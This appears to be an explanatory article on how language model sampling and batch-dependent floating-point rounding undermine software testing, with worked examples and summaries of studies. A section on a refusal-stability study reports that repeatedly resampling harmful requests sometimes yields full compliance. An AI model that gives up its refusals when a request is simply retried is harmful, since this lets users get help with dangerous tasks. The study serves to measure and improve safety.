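# How varying language model outputs undermine software verification

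## What software testing assumes about repeatable behavior

Software verification gathers evidence that a program meets its specification. Engineers read the code, analyze it mathematically and, most of all, run it on chosen inputs and check the outputs. These practices developed around deterministic programs, which give the same output for the same input under the same stated conditions. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not usually behave that way. When a user asks a model the same question twice, the second answer will often differ in wording, and sometimes in substance. Developers now build these models into products that act on the answers, so it matters which verification practices still work. That depends on where each practice relies on repeatable behavior.

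### Programs as functions

The simplest picture of a program is a mathematical function. It takes an input *x* and a starting state *s* (whatever the program has stored from before) and returns an output *y*. Lee (2006), in *The problem with threads*, fills the picture in. A sequential program is a list of instructions *p*, and each instruction is itself a function that turns one state of the machine into the next. If *b*ₙ is the state after *n* steps, a control function *c* reads that state and returns the position of the next instruction, which the machine then applies:

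$$b_{n+1} = p(c(b_n))(b_n)$$

The starting state *b*₀, which in this formalism includes the input, determines every later state, including the final one if the program halts. The survey *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008) uses the same idea in its general definition of a deterministic system as one whose current state and input uniquely determine its future state.

A small program might calculate the largest safe dose of a drug for a child. The rule is 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, up to 1,000 milligrams, minus whatever the child has already had that day. The weight is the input, and the record of earlier doses is the state.

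A test case pairs an input and a starting state with an expected result. Here the input is 20 kilograms, the starting state is that nothing has been given yet, and the expected result is 300 milligrams. The test oracle is the rule for deciding whether an output passes or fails, and in this case the output must equal 300. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) includes much looser oracles, such as keyword checks, measures of similarity in meaning and human judgment. Structural coverage measures which parts of the code a set of tests has run. The 20-kilogram test doesn't run the code for the ceiling, so full coverage needs another test with, say, an 80-kilogram teenager. A regression test is one that engineers rerun after a change to see whether something that worked has stopped working. Bug reproduction means making a reported failure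 happen again so that a developer can watch it and find the cause.

### What one passing run establishes

Behind an ordinary passing test stands a short argument that testers hardly ever write down:

1. Started in state *s* with input *x*, the program returned *y*, and the oracle accepted *y*.
2. The program is deterministic, so it returns *y* whenever it starts in *s* with input *x*.
3. The oracle gives *y* the same verdict every time.
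4. Therefore the program will pass on *x*, started in *s*, every time.

Only the first premise is an observation. The conclusion applies a single run's result to every future run on that input, but not to a different input, such as a child weighing 21 kilograms. Testers need separate arguments to extend the result to nearby inputs.

If a program is not deterministic, passing a test once shows only that it can pass. A program that fails a test in three runs out of ten still has a 70% chance of passing on the first run. *AgentAssay* (2026) presents a method for regression testing of AI agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out tasks by calling other software. It identifies two assumptions of traditional testing that agents violate, determinism and the binary verdict (a test either passes or fails). These are arguably not separate assumptions, because "this program passes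 the test" describes the program, rather than a single run, only if the program would do the same thing again.

Code coverage assumes that a test would behave the same way if it were run again. A tool marks the lines that the test executed, and the team then treats them as checked. Suppose the 80-kilogram test reached the ceiling code and returned 1,000. The mark on that code is still useful next week only if the same input will again reach it and produce 1,000. Otherwise, the mark records only what the code did in one run. This is true even of the strictest coverage measures, including the modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) used for flight software.

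Regression testing uses a change in a test's result to detect a fault introduced by a change in the program. Suppose the old version of a dose program passed a test with an input of 20 kilograms and the new version fails it. If the input, the state and the machine are the same as before, the change in the program must have caused the failure. But if the old version might also have failed on a second try, the failure is much weaker evidence against the new code. Engineers already call a test "flaky" if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing under test has changed. The AI Alliance's *Testing Problems Caused by Generative AI Nondeterminism*, a guide for application developers, describes the ideal case as a test that never fails unless a regression makes it fail.

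Debugging depends on repeatable behavior. Suppose a nurse reports that a dosing program allowed 3,000 milligrams for a 20-kilogram child with two earlier doses on record. The developer enters the same weight and record, gets 3,000 again, steps through the instructions to find the fault, repairs it, and enters the case once more. Every repetition relies on the program being deterministic, especially the last, because a correct answer after the repair is evidence for the repair only if the unrepaired program would have given 3,000 again. Reproducing a failure is more laborious with AI agents. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), it requires controlling, replaying or at least logging the random elements in a run, and current testing frameworks give little help with any of these.

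### Four properties that go by the name "unpredictable"

People who call a language model unpredictable may mean that it makes random choices, that nobody can reproduce its results, that small changes in input cause large changes in output, or that nobody can see how it works inside. These properties often occur together, but each undermines testing in a different way.

A program that simulates a fair die produces unpredictable rolls with a well-understood distribution. In 6,000 rolls, the number of sixes will be within 60 of 1,000 about 96 percent of the time. The rolls may also be repeatable, because most programs get their random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed gives the same sequence. The program is therefore deterministic if the seed counts as part of the input, but not if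 the seed comes from somewhere the tester cannot see. Lee (2021) argues more generally in *Determinism* that determinism is a property of models of systems, not of physical systems, and that it depends on how one defines the inputs and the behavior.

A program's results can also vary between runs when it uses no random numbers. The 2006 paper on threads (sequences of instructions that run side by side and share memory) gives the example of a program that stores a value and notifies its other parts whenever the value changes. If two threads set the value at nearly the same moment, the notices may go out in the opposite order from the changes, leaving the rest of the program with the wrong value. Whether this happens depends on which thread the machine advances first, which the tester doesn't choose and usually doesn't see.

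The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) illustrates sensitivity to small changes with a picture of a school bus. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labels the picture correctly, but after an alteration too slight for a human eye to notice, it labels the picture "ostrich". AlexNet makes no random choice when it classifies an image, so it should label the altered picture "ostrich" on every run, and a test on that picture would be repeatable. However, a pass on one picture does not guarantee a pass on another that looks just like it.

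An engineer can print all the millions of numbers inside a large neural network and still not know how the network defines the features it extracts from an image. The National Academies conclude that nobody can inspect such a model's internals to find errors or gaps in what its training data covered. This opacity rules out reading the code as an alternative to testing, so engineers have to rely more on tests, but it doesn't make test results less repeatable.

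Determinism is also different from predictability, though the two have long been confused in philosophy and physics. *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) denies that determinism implies predictability. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Causal Determinism* adds the converse, that parts of the world could be highly predictable even if the world is not deterministic. In *Determinism, Complexity, and Predictability in Computer Performance*, Garland, James and Bradley (2013) treated computers as deterministic systems and tried to forecast how heavily various programs would load the memory and the processor from one moment to the next. This was easy for some simple programs but not for gcc, a widely used compiler. They conjecture that complexity can overwhelm a forecasting model even when the underlying system is deterministic.

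Testing does not require anyone to predict an output from theory, only that the same input produce the same output each time. Of the four properties, then, unrepeatability is the one that prevents a tester from concluding from one pass that all later runs will pass. Random choice is a common cause of unrepeatability, but fixing the seed can make random choices repeatable, and threads can cause unrepeatability without any random choice.

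### Repeatability as an engineering achievement

Computers are subject to heat, electrical noise and manufacturing defects, and they behave repeatably only because engineers designed them to. *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* counts synchronous digital logic (circuits that update in step with a clock) and single-threaded programs among the deterministic models that made the digital revolution possible. Other branches of engineering have never had this repeatability. In *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, Martin Fowler points out that structural engineers build in tolerance for factors they cannot measure, and wonders whether language models mark the point at which software engineers must start doing the same.

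Concurrency had already weakened the arrangement. When two threads run together, either may supply the next instruction, so Lee has to replace the equation above with

$$b_{n+1} = p_i(c(b_n))(b_n), \quad i \in \{1, 2\}$$

and the starting state no longer fixes the outcome. Two threads of only ten instructions each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Lee's own group at Berkeley found out what this means for testing. In early 2000 they wrote the core of Ptolemy II, a modeling environment, under an unusually careful regime for academic software: design reviews, code reviews that included concurrency experts, nightly builds, and regression tests that reached 100 percent code coverage. The system became widely used, and every use exercised the code in question. In April 2004 it deadlocked, which is to say that threads were waiting for one another and none could go on. The tests had executed every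 line. They had not executed every order of the lines, and a pass in one order had told the group nothing about the others. Lee grants that the process caught many concurrency bugs, but he concludes that testing might never reveal all the problems in nontrivial multithreaded code.

Most software teams handled variation by isolating it from the core logic. The AI Alliance guide describes the standard method, in which developers put the clock, the database or the thread scheduler behind an interface and, during tests, replace it with a "test double" that always returns the same thing. The core logic then runs deterministically, and the old argument applies to it. This works because the varying parts are peripheral, but a generative model usually supplies the function that the product exists to provide. If a test double replaced the model in a haiku-writing application, the tests would not check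 the application's ability to write haiku.

In *An age of experimentation*, a September 2026 talk at the BlueHat Asia security conference in Singapore, OpenAI security researcher Thomas Dullien argues that computer scientists take determinism for granted, although it is fragile and generations of electrical and process engineers worked to maintain it. He describes a contract between hardware and software under which the hardware's internal behavior may vary as long as the visible meaning of a program stays stable. In his account, determinism has eroded in three stages. Row hammer, a fault in which rapid access to one row of memory cells flips bits in neighboring rows, showed him that computers are only "average case deterministic". Spectre, an attack that recovers secrets from the traces of instructions a processor has run ahead of time on a guess, ended determinism of timing. Language models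 then ended "semantic determinism". His example is the automated pipeline that tests each software change before release. The pipeline tests something once to check that it still behaves as it did last time, and randomness inside the product makes that comparison unreliable.

The last stage seems different in kind from the other two. Row hammer is a defect that manufacturers try to remove, and a Spectre attack leaves the program's official results correct, so despite both, testers could still take one passing run as evidence that the next would pass. A language model's results vary in normal operation, and for many uses people want that variation. "Death" is too strong a word for computing as a whole, and Dullien says it is unclear how much determinism will remain. When a model writes code, the result is an ordinary program that engineers can test in the usual way. The problem arises when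 a product calls a model while the product is running. This problem is not entirely new. According to the AI Alliance guide, Adrian Cockcroft remarked that Netflix met similar problems around 2008, when a changing catalog and personal recommendations meant that every user saw a different result, and its engineers had to build new testing tools.

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software around the model turns the scores into probabilities, selects one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the selection is normally a random draw from those probabilities, and that a setting called temperature controls how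 varied the draws are. A 300-token answer therefore takes 300 draws, and each draw changes the text the model uses to compute the next scores.

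## How sampling gives one prompt many possible answers

Each of those draws goes through the same few steps, and one draw can be enough to change what a product does. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, illustrate this with a customer-support agent that has received a message about a refund. In a simplified version of their example, the agent can look up the order, escalate the case to a person, or ask the customer for more detail. It acts by writing the name of a tool, so its choice comes down to one token. (A real model would split a name like `lookup_order` into several tokens, but the first one that differs between two names settles the matter.)

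### One step of generation

The model converts the text so far into a long list of numbers and compares that list with a stored list for each token in its vocabulary. Each comparison yields a raw score, called a logit, which can be positive or negative. A real vocabulary has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, but suppose only three matter here. The token for looking up the order has a logit of 2, the token for escalating has 1, and the token for asking has 0.

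The software around the model divides every logit by the temperature *T* and turns the results into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*. The exponential makes every number positive, and dividing by the total makes them add up to 1. At *T* = 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so looking up the order gets 7.39/11.11, or 0.665. Other temperatures give other probabilities from the same logits:

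| Temperature | Look up | Escalate | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

At a given temperature, the tokens' probabilities depend only on the gaps between their logits. The logit for escalating is 1 lower than the logit for looking up, so escalating is always $e^{-1/T}$ times as likely. That ratio is 0.37 at *T* = 1 and about 0.00005 at *T* = 0.1. The formula is undefined at *T* = 0 because it divides by the temperature, so software usually takes the token with the highest logit instead of sampling, which is called greedy decoding.

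Many systems also shorten the list of possible tokens before sampling from it. Top-*k* sampling keeps the *k* most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With *k* = 2 and *T* = 1, the agent can no longer ask for detail, and the probabilities of the other two options rise to 0.731 and 0.269. Top-*p* sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. At *p* = 0.9 this also leaves two tokens, because 0.665 and 0.245 add up to 0.910. At *p* = 0.6 it leaves one, so the choice is no longer random. A tester who uses a stricter cutoff than the product will therefore never see some of the product's possible behavior.

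To choose a token, the software lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and picks a random number *u* in that range. If *u* is below 0.665, the agent looks up the order. If *u* is between 0.665 and 0.910, the agent escalates, and if it is higher, the agent asks. A draw of 0.70 sends the case to a person. At *T* = 0.5, the agent would look up the order on the same draw, because the range for that action extends to 0.867. The software appends the chosen token, and the cycle starts again.

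If a thousand customers sent this message at *T* = 1, about 245 would reach a person and about 90 would get a question back.

### How one token changes the rest of a run

If the agent writes "escalate" in one run and "look up" in another, the model computes all later logits in the two runs from different texts. The runs then have different probabilities at every step, and they can keep diverging even if all the later random draws happen to match. By Hydari and Iqbal's count, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows up to 50,000²⁰ continuations of twenty tokens, or about 9.5 × 10⁹³, though almost all of them are extremely improbable.

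Often the difference is harmless. One answer opens with "Your order" and another with "The order", and both give the same delivery date. A tester who compares texts word by word will flag many differences like this.

An agent is less forgiving, because other software acts on what the model writes. Hydari and Iqbal describe each round of an agent's work as a chain:

$$\text{state} \to \text{text} \to \text{action} \to \text{observation} \to \text{next state}$$

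At the start of a round, the state consists of the goal, the conversation, stored memory, the available tools and the relevant part of the outside world. The model uses this state to generate a text. Ordinary code extracts an action from the text and executes it. The agent then receives an observation, such as the details of an order, and updates its state. Sampling occurs when the model generates the text, so every later step depends on which text came out.

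Suppose that in one run the model looks up the order, finds that it qualifies and issues the refund, which adds an entry to the shop's database. In a second run, the model escalates the case, and no money moves until someone reads it. The tester can't repeat the first run just by sending the message again, because the lookup would find an order that already has a refund. The sampled token has changed both the output of this test and the starting state of the next one.

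Small differences in text can change the result. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a data agent that may query a database for records whose status is "active", or for those whose status is "active" or "pending". The two queries differ by only a few tokens, but any total the agent computes from the results may be different. Longer runs are also more likely to vary. If an agent faces 20 independent decisions and has a 95% chance of making its usual choice at each, it will make the usual choice every time in only 36% of runs.

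### What a seed fixes

The random numbers normally come from a pseudo-random generator, so a tester who controls the seed controls the draws. Hydari and Iqbal show why this can make sampling repeatable. They consider two copies of a model with the same weights, the same text so far and generators in the same state. If the same text gives the same logits, the copies have the same probabilities. Their generators also supply the same *u*, so both select the same token. After both append it, their texts still match and their generators are still in the same state, so the next token matches too. The tutorial includes a script that runs two copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on an ordinary processor. Both copies draw from the 50 most likely tokens with matching seeds and should produce identical text.

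That argument depends on an assumption about the computer that commercial servers often violate, for reasons unrelated to sampling. Fixing the seed also can't prevent a web page or database row from changing, or a tool from timing out.

A seed fixes the random numbers but not the tokens they select, so using the same seed before and after a prompt change doesn't isolate the effect of the change. Suppose a developer adds a sentence to the support agent's instructions, and the probability of looking up the order falls from 0.665 to 0.640. With a draw of 0.65, the old version looks up the order and the new one escalates, even though the probability shifted by only 2.5 percentage points. If one version also writes a longer text, it uses more random numbers, and from then on the two versions make corresponding decisions with different draws.

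If the model produces the same logits each time, a test that passes with seed 42 will pass on every later run with the same message, starting state and seed. But customers' requests will use other seeds, and the result with seed 42 is no better evidence about those requests than any other single run.

### Which settings users can still change

Developers who wanted steadier output used to set the temperature to zero. Several of the most capable commercial models no longer let them.

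GPT-5 accepts only the default temperature, which is 1. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message that follows a request for a temperature of 0.2. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, therefore could not set the temperature when they used GPT-5 to write test cases for 43 requirements in Alloy, a language for formal specifications. They ran the whole task three times to see how much the results varied. Of the 258 test cases requested in each run, 11, 7 and 12 were invalid. The success rate stayed close to 96%, and they concluded that nondeterminism did not seem to affect overall effectiveness significantly. That conclusion is fair for the total, but the number of valid test cases changed from run to run for 10 of the 43 requirements, which would matter to anyone who depended on one of those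 ten.

OpenAI kept this restriction after GPT-5. In its guide *Using GPT-6*, it tells developers to remove temperature and top-*p* from their requests unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none". Reasoning effort controls how much the model reasons before it answers. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer the "none" level, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so developers can't use either sampling setting with those two models.

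Anthropic has also restricted sampling settings. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says that temperature, top-*p* and top-*k* were removed starting with Claude Opus 4.7. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page, users of that model on Amazon's cloud must leave temperature unset or at 1.0, cannot set top-*p* below 0.99, and cannot use top-*k*. For the newer Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit all three, and some values return an error. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 is apparently an exception, since Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 2026 still discuss requests that set these values. The documentation for Kimi, a model family from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also says that temperature cannot be changed for a type of model that supports "thinking".

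OpenAI is also phasing out the seed setting, which its reference page for programmers, *Create chat completion*, marks as deprecated. Even where the setting works, OpenAI promises only a "best effort" to return the same result for the same seed and settings, and does not guarantee it.

A team that builds on one of these models has to test it at the provider's setting, which for GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 is a temperature of 1. Reasoning models add more randomness because, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, a reasoning trace is also a sequence of generated tokens, so hundreds or thousands of random draws may have shaped the answer before its first visible word. People who run open-weight models on their own machines can control all the sampling settings, and researchers who study the effects of sampling tend to use such models.

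### How often the draw changes a refusal

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, December 2025, revised October 2026) measured how often sampling changes whether a model refuses a harmful request. Larsen gave 876 requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, which produced 70,080 responses. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged whether each response refused, complied, or complied in part with caveats.

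The table gives the percentage of requests whose label changed at least once, first across the five seeds at each temperature and then across all 20 configurations.

| Model | *T* = 0 | *T* = 0.3 | *T* = 0.7 | *T* = 1 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
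| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

Most requests got the same label every time, and most of those labels were refusals. But 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, got more than one label. The last column is higher than the others partly because 20 attempts give a label more chances to change than five do. The single-temperature columns are closer to what would happen in a benchmark, since most benchmarks fix the temperature.

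The label changes in the first column need a different explanation, because at *T* = 0 the software makes no random draws. Some come from the servers' arithmetic and some from the judge. Larsen left the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, at its default temperature of 1, so the test oracle also sampled its outputs and could label identical responses differently. For 154 of the requests, Qwen 2.5's five greedy responses were identical to the byte, yet the judge gave nine of those sets mixed labels. With Llama, this happened for only one request out of 643. At least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 label changes at zero therefore came from the judge. Larsen could not run this check on the other two models.

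A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labeled the responses from two of the models and agreed with the first judge on 89.1% of them. When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the share of requests with a changed label fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating this drop as a measure of judge error, since the filter also removes borderline responses.

For more than half of the requests that changed label, the responses varied only between refusal and partial compliance. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests changed label, but the figure is only 11.4% if partial compliance counts as refusal.

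Many of the unstable requests involve copyright. Larsen used keywords to identify 112 copyright requests and classed 89.3% as unstable, meaning that fewer than 80% of the responses to a request shared a label. By the same measure, 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable. These percentages imply at least 132 unstable requests, more than Larsen reports for any single model, so they probably combine several models' responses and are only a rough guide. The pattern is plausible because it is unclear how much of a song a model may quote, and inconsistent responses about lyrics are less worrying than inconsistent responses about explosives.

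These numbers may not hold for current commercial systems, mainly because the study tested smaller models. Larsen leaves open whether larger models are more consistent. The requests were also plain, without the disguises that attackers use. The study does show that a single response can differ from how a model usually treats a request, even when the model's overall refusal rate looks stable.

A user who gets a refusal may succeed by asking again. Of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, 454 produced full compliance at least once in 20 attempts. For half of those 454, Larsen estimates an average of two or fewer attempts before the first success. That half includes requests the models usually granted, so the estimate does not mean that two attempts will overcome a typical refusal.

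### The greedy answer as one path

Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical products. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) makes tests more repeatable where a provider allows it. But a team that tests at temperature 0 when its product runs at 1 may be checking an answer that customers hardly ever receive.

If the likeliest token had a probability of 0.665 at every step, sampling would reproduce a ten-token greedy answer only 1.7% of the time. Even at 0.99 per step, a 300-token greedy answer would appear in about 5% of runs. Most of the other runs might give the same advice in different words, but greedy decoding can also get the typical behavior wrong. Suppose the support agent can start its reply with "look up" (probability 0.4), "escalate" (0.3) or "transfer" (0.3), and the last two both send the case to a person. A greedy test will show the agent looking up the order every time,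 although 60% of customers will reach a person under sampling.

Rare behavior is even easier to miss. If the agent issues an unjustified refund in 2% of sampled runs, a greedy test may never show it, no matter how many times the team repeats it. A shop with 10,000 such conversations a day would pay out about 200 unjustified refunds.

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) take this objection furthest. They argue that a language model represents a probability distribution over answers, not a fixed function from prompts to answers, and that reducing it to one answer per prompt hides what testers most need to know. They report that deterministic runs underestimate the risk of rare but dangerous outputs, which appeared only when they used many samples and varied the prompts. Deterministic runs may also overestimate risk in some cases. In Larsen's data, full compliance was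 lowest at *T* = 1, at 3.0%, though Larsen suspects that some high-temperature answers were too incoherent to count as help.

Joshi and colleagues also oppose deterministic output as the default goal for deployed systems, but their case here is weaker. If a product uses greedy decoding, its customers get the greedy answer, so testing that answer makes sense. Greedy text can become repetitive, though, and some methods depend on variation. Self-consistency, for instance, samples several solutions to a problem and takes a vote on the final answer, which is pointless if all the solutions are the same. Still, a shop that wants its refund policy applied the same way every time may well prefer repeatability.

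Greedy decoding gives one answer per prompt, but customers do not all send the same prompt. Joshi and colleagues report that models which looked perfectly reliable on a standard wording had a substantial chance of failing on paraphrased or reordered versions. A customer who writes "I want my money back" instead of "Please refund my order" gives the model a different prompt, and the greedy answer may call a different tool.

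## Why answers can differ even at temperature zero

Greedy decoding removes the random draws, but answers can still change from run to run. The servers' arithmetic caused some of the label changes that Larsen found at temperature 0. Anthropic warns developers that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0.

A computer rounds as it adds numbers, so the order of addition affects the total. That order depends on how many requests the server is processing together, which depends on how busy the server is. The resulting changes in the logits are tiny, but they can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied.

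### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store the numbers in a language model in floating point, a kind of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits, so they may round results. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab that allows three digits, the exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but the computer stores 1,250.

How much a sum loses depends on how large the running total is at each step, and so on the order of the terms. Take 0.1 and 1e20, which is a 1 followed by twenty zeros:

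$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In floating-point arithmetic, adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to change it. Cancelling the huge numbers first leaves 0.1. In a less extreme example, Thinking Machines Lab took four numbers between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1 together with their negatives, so the true total was zero. Adding the eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

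To compute one of a language model's logits, the computer multiplies two long lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. The layers before that step consist largely of similar sums.

### How the batch sets the order

Language models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores that run in parallel. Using a whole GPU for one customer's request would be wasteful, so the server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together.

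The routines that do the arithmetic are called kernels, and a fast kernel keeps all the cores busy. With a large batch, each core can compute its own share of the sums in full. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and then combine the partial totals. For example, a sum of 100 numbers might become five sums of 20. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but the rounding happens in different places.

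*God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) includes real kernel code that calculates the number of parts from the batch size. For long texts, the formula gives nine parts in a batch of 8 requests and three parts in a batch of 32.

A kernel is batch invariant if a request's result does not depend on which or how many other requests are in the batch. In a slightly simplified version of their definition, a kernel *K* is batch invariant if, for every request *x* and any two batches *B* and *B*′ that contain it,

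$$K(B)_i = K(B')_{i'}$$

where *i* and *i*′ are the positions of *x* in the two batches and the results must match in every bit. Most kernels don't have to meet this standard. Developers usually accept a new one if it is fast and its results are close enough to those of a reference version. Bao and colleagues examined 83 published kernels that AI agents had written, and 19 of them violated batch invariance.

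### Why parallel threads are mostly not to blame

Many engineers used to attribute the variation to GPU cores finishing at unpredictable times. If each core adds its contribution to a shared total as soon as it is ready, the order of addition changes from run to run. This is the same kind of race between threads that Lee's tests of Ptolemy II failed to catch.

In September 2025, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab argued that this account is mostly wrong for language models. Such races can happen on a GPU, but the forward pass, the computation that turns a text into logits, typically contains no operations that allow them. In their test, multiplying the same two large matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gave exactly the same result every time. But when they multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, the two results for that row differed, although each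 was the same on every run.

A server's forward pass is therefore deterministic if the whole batch counts as its input, but not from the point of view of a user, who supplies only one of the requests in the batch. This illustrates Lee's point that determinism depends on what one counts as an input. Relying on an ordinary passing test means assuming that the tester has fixed the input and the starting state, but here the tester doesn't control the part of the input that comes from other users.

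The correction matters for testing because the two explanations predict different results from reruns. Racing threads would eventually produce visible variation if a test were repeated, but if the batch is responsible, an idle server processes a batch of one each time and may always return the same answer. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports an experiment that sent requests one at a time, with greedy decoding and no reuse of earlier work, and ran the whole workload twice in ten configurations. All 277,280 tokens and their probabilities matched. A thousand passes under such conditions amount to a single observation and do not show how the same request would behave on a busy server.

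### One prompt and 1,000 greedy answers

Thinking Machines Lab also measured how much the batch can change an answer. They gave a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and had it generate 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". They split at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and the other eight with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. But the most common complete text appeared only 78 times, so the 992 answers that agreed at token 103 must have split repeatedly after that. If a tester had saved any one of these texts as the expected answer and required an exact match, more than 92% of the runs would have failed.

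When the researchers switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is good evidence that the batch caused the variation, because the model, prompt and temperature stayed the same. However, the test used only one prompt, and a long one-paragraph biography has many points where different phrasings are equally good, so the 80 texts don't indicate how much a typical answer varies.

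### How close two tokens must be

Whether a shift in the logits changes the answer depends on the logit gap, the difference between the two highest logits at a given step. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) defines it as

$$\Delta_t = z_t^{(1)} - z_t^{(2)}$$

where the two terms are the highest and second-highest logits at step *t*. If rounding moves the two logits toward each other by more than the gap, the second token wins. Every later token then follows from a different text.

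A small gap means the model assigns two tokens almost the same probability. With a gap of 0.05 at temperature 1, the softmax formula makes the second token 95% as likely as the first. The choice can still matter, because the support agent might assign almost the same probability to "look up" and "escalate", and the customer would notice which one it picked.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batching reverses the top two tokens. They ran fixed passages through a model one at a time, repeated this as a control, and then ran the passages in batches, comparing the highest-scoring next token at each position. That token never differed between the two one-at-a-time runs.

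Most of their measurements come from Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has only half a billion parameters. In one run, apparently on an older NVIDIA T4 GPU, they compared single requests with batches of 32 at 32,640 positions. The top token changed at 62 positions (0.19%), all of them among the 1,405 with a gap below 0.05.

A separate run on a newer L4 GPU compared three number formats, again at 32,640 positions and with batches of 32. The formats keep different numbers of binary digits, so they differ in how precisely they can represent a logit.

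| Format | Digits kept (bits) | Smallest change in the gap | Top token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 23 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.0078 | 45 |
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0625 | 320 |

The third column follows from the second. Between 8 and 16, for example, BF16 can represent only numbers that are 0.0625 apart. If "look up" has a logit of 12.5 and "escalate" has the next lower value, 12.4375, their order reverses when the first moves down one step and the second moves up one. FP16 keeps three more bits, which makes its steps 2³ = 8 times finer, and the measured changes were smaller by exactly that factor. About half the positions showed no change in either 16-bit format, because the error was less than one step and rounding removed it.

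Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty suggest using FP32 to get repeatable results, which takes roughly twice the memory and computation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) supports this suggestion. Across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, results from greedy decoding were almost perfectly reproducible in FP32, less so in FP16 and quite unstable in BF16.

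The 0.05 cutoff comes from the T4 run and shouldn't be taken as a general safety limit. In a later experiment, the same researchers trained the small Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it in BF16, where the top token changed at gaps of up to 0.5. *Same Request, Different Answer* reports a more gradual decline in changes as the gap grew, for a 7-billion-parameter model with compressed weights. Its logits shifted because of a different source of rounding, the reuse of work from earlier requests. The top token changed at 19 of the 42 positions with a gap below 0.1, at 4 of the 629 with a gap between 1 and 3, and at none of the 8,038 above 3. In both studies the risk is at small gaps, but how small depends on the hardware, the number format and the kernels.

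Batching can change many answers even if it rarely changes the top token. In the GSM8K experiment, it changed the top token at 197 of about 30,000 steps, or roughly 0.65%. The 256 answers averaged 119 tokens. If the 197 changes fell at random among the answers, about 54% of the answers would contain at least one. When the researchers let the model write freely, 53.8% of its answers differed between a batch of one and a batch of 32.

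Penalizing small gaps during training reduced the number of changes from 197 to 128 and the share of answers that differed to 38.1%, but accuracy on the problems also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining changes occurred at the same typical gap as before. Training can make near-ties rarer, but it doesn't affect the size of the rounding errors, so it can't guarantee repeatable output.

It is unclear how well these rates apply to large commercial models. Two 7-billion-parameter models had rates of 1.04% and 0.42%, but the researchers loaded them with 4-bit weights, which changes the arithmetic. They call these figures indicative.

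### When a test bench looks deterministic by accident

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that the variation vanished at some combinations of text length and batch size, so a repeatability test that used only those combinations could miss it.

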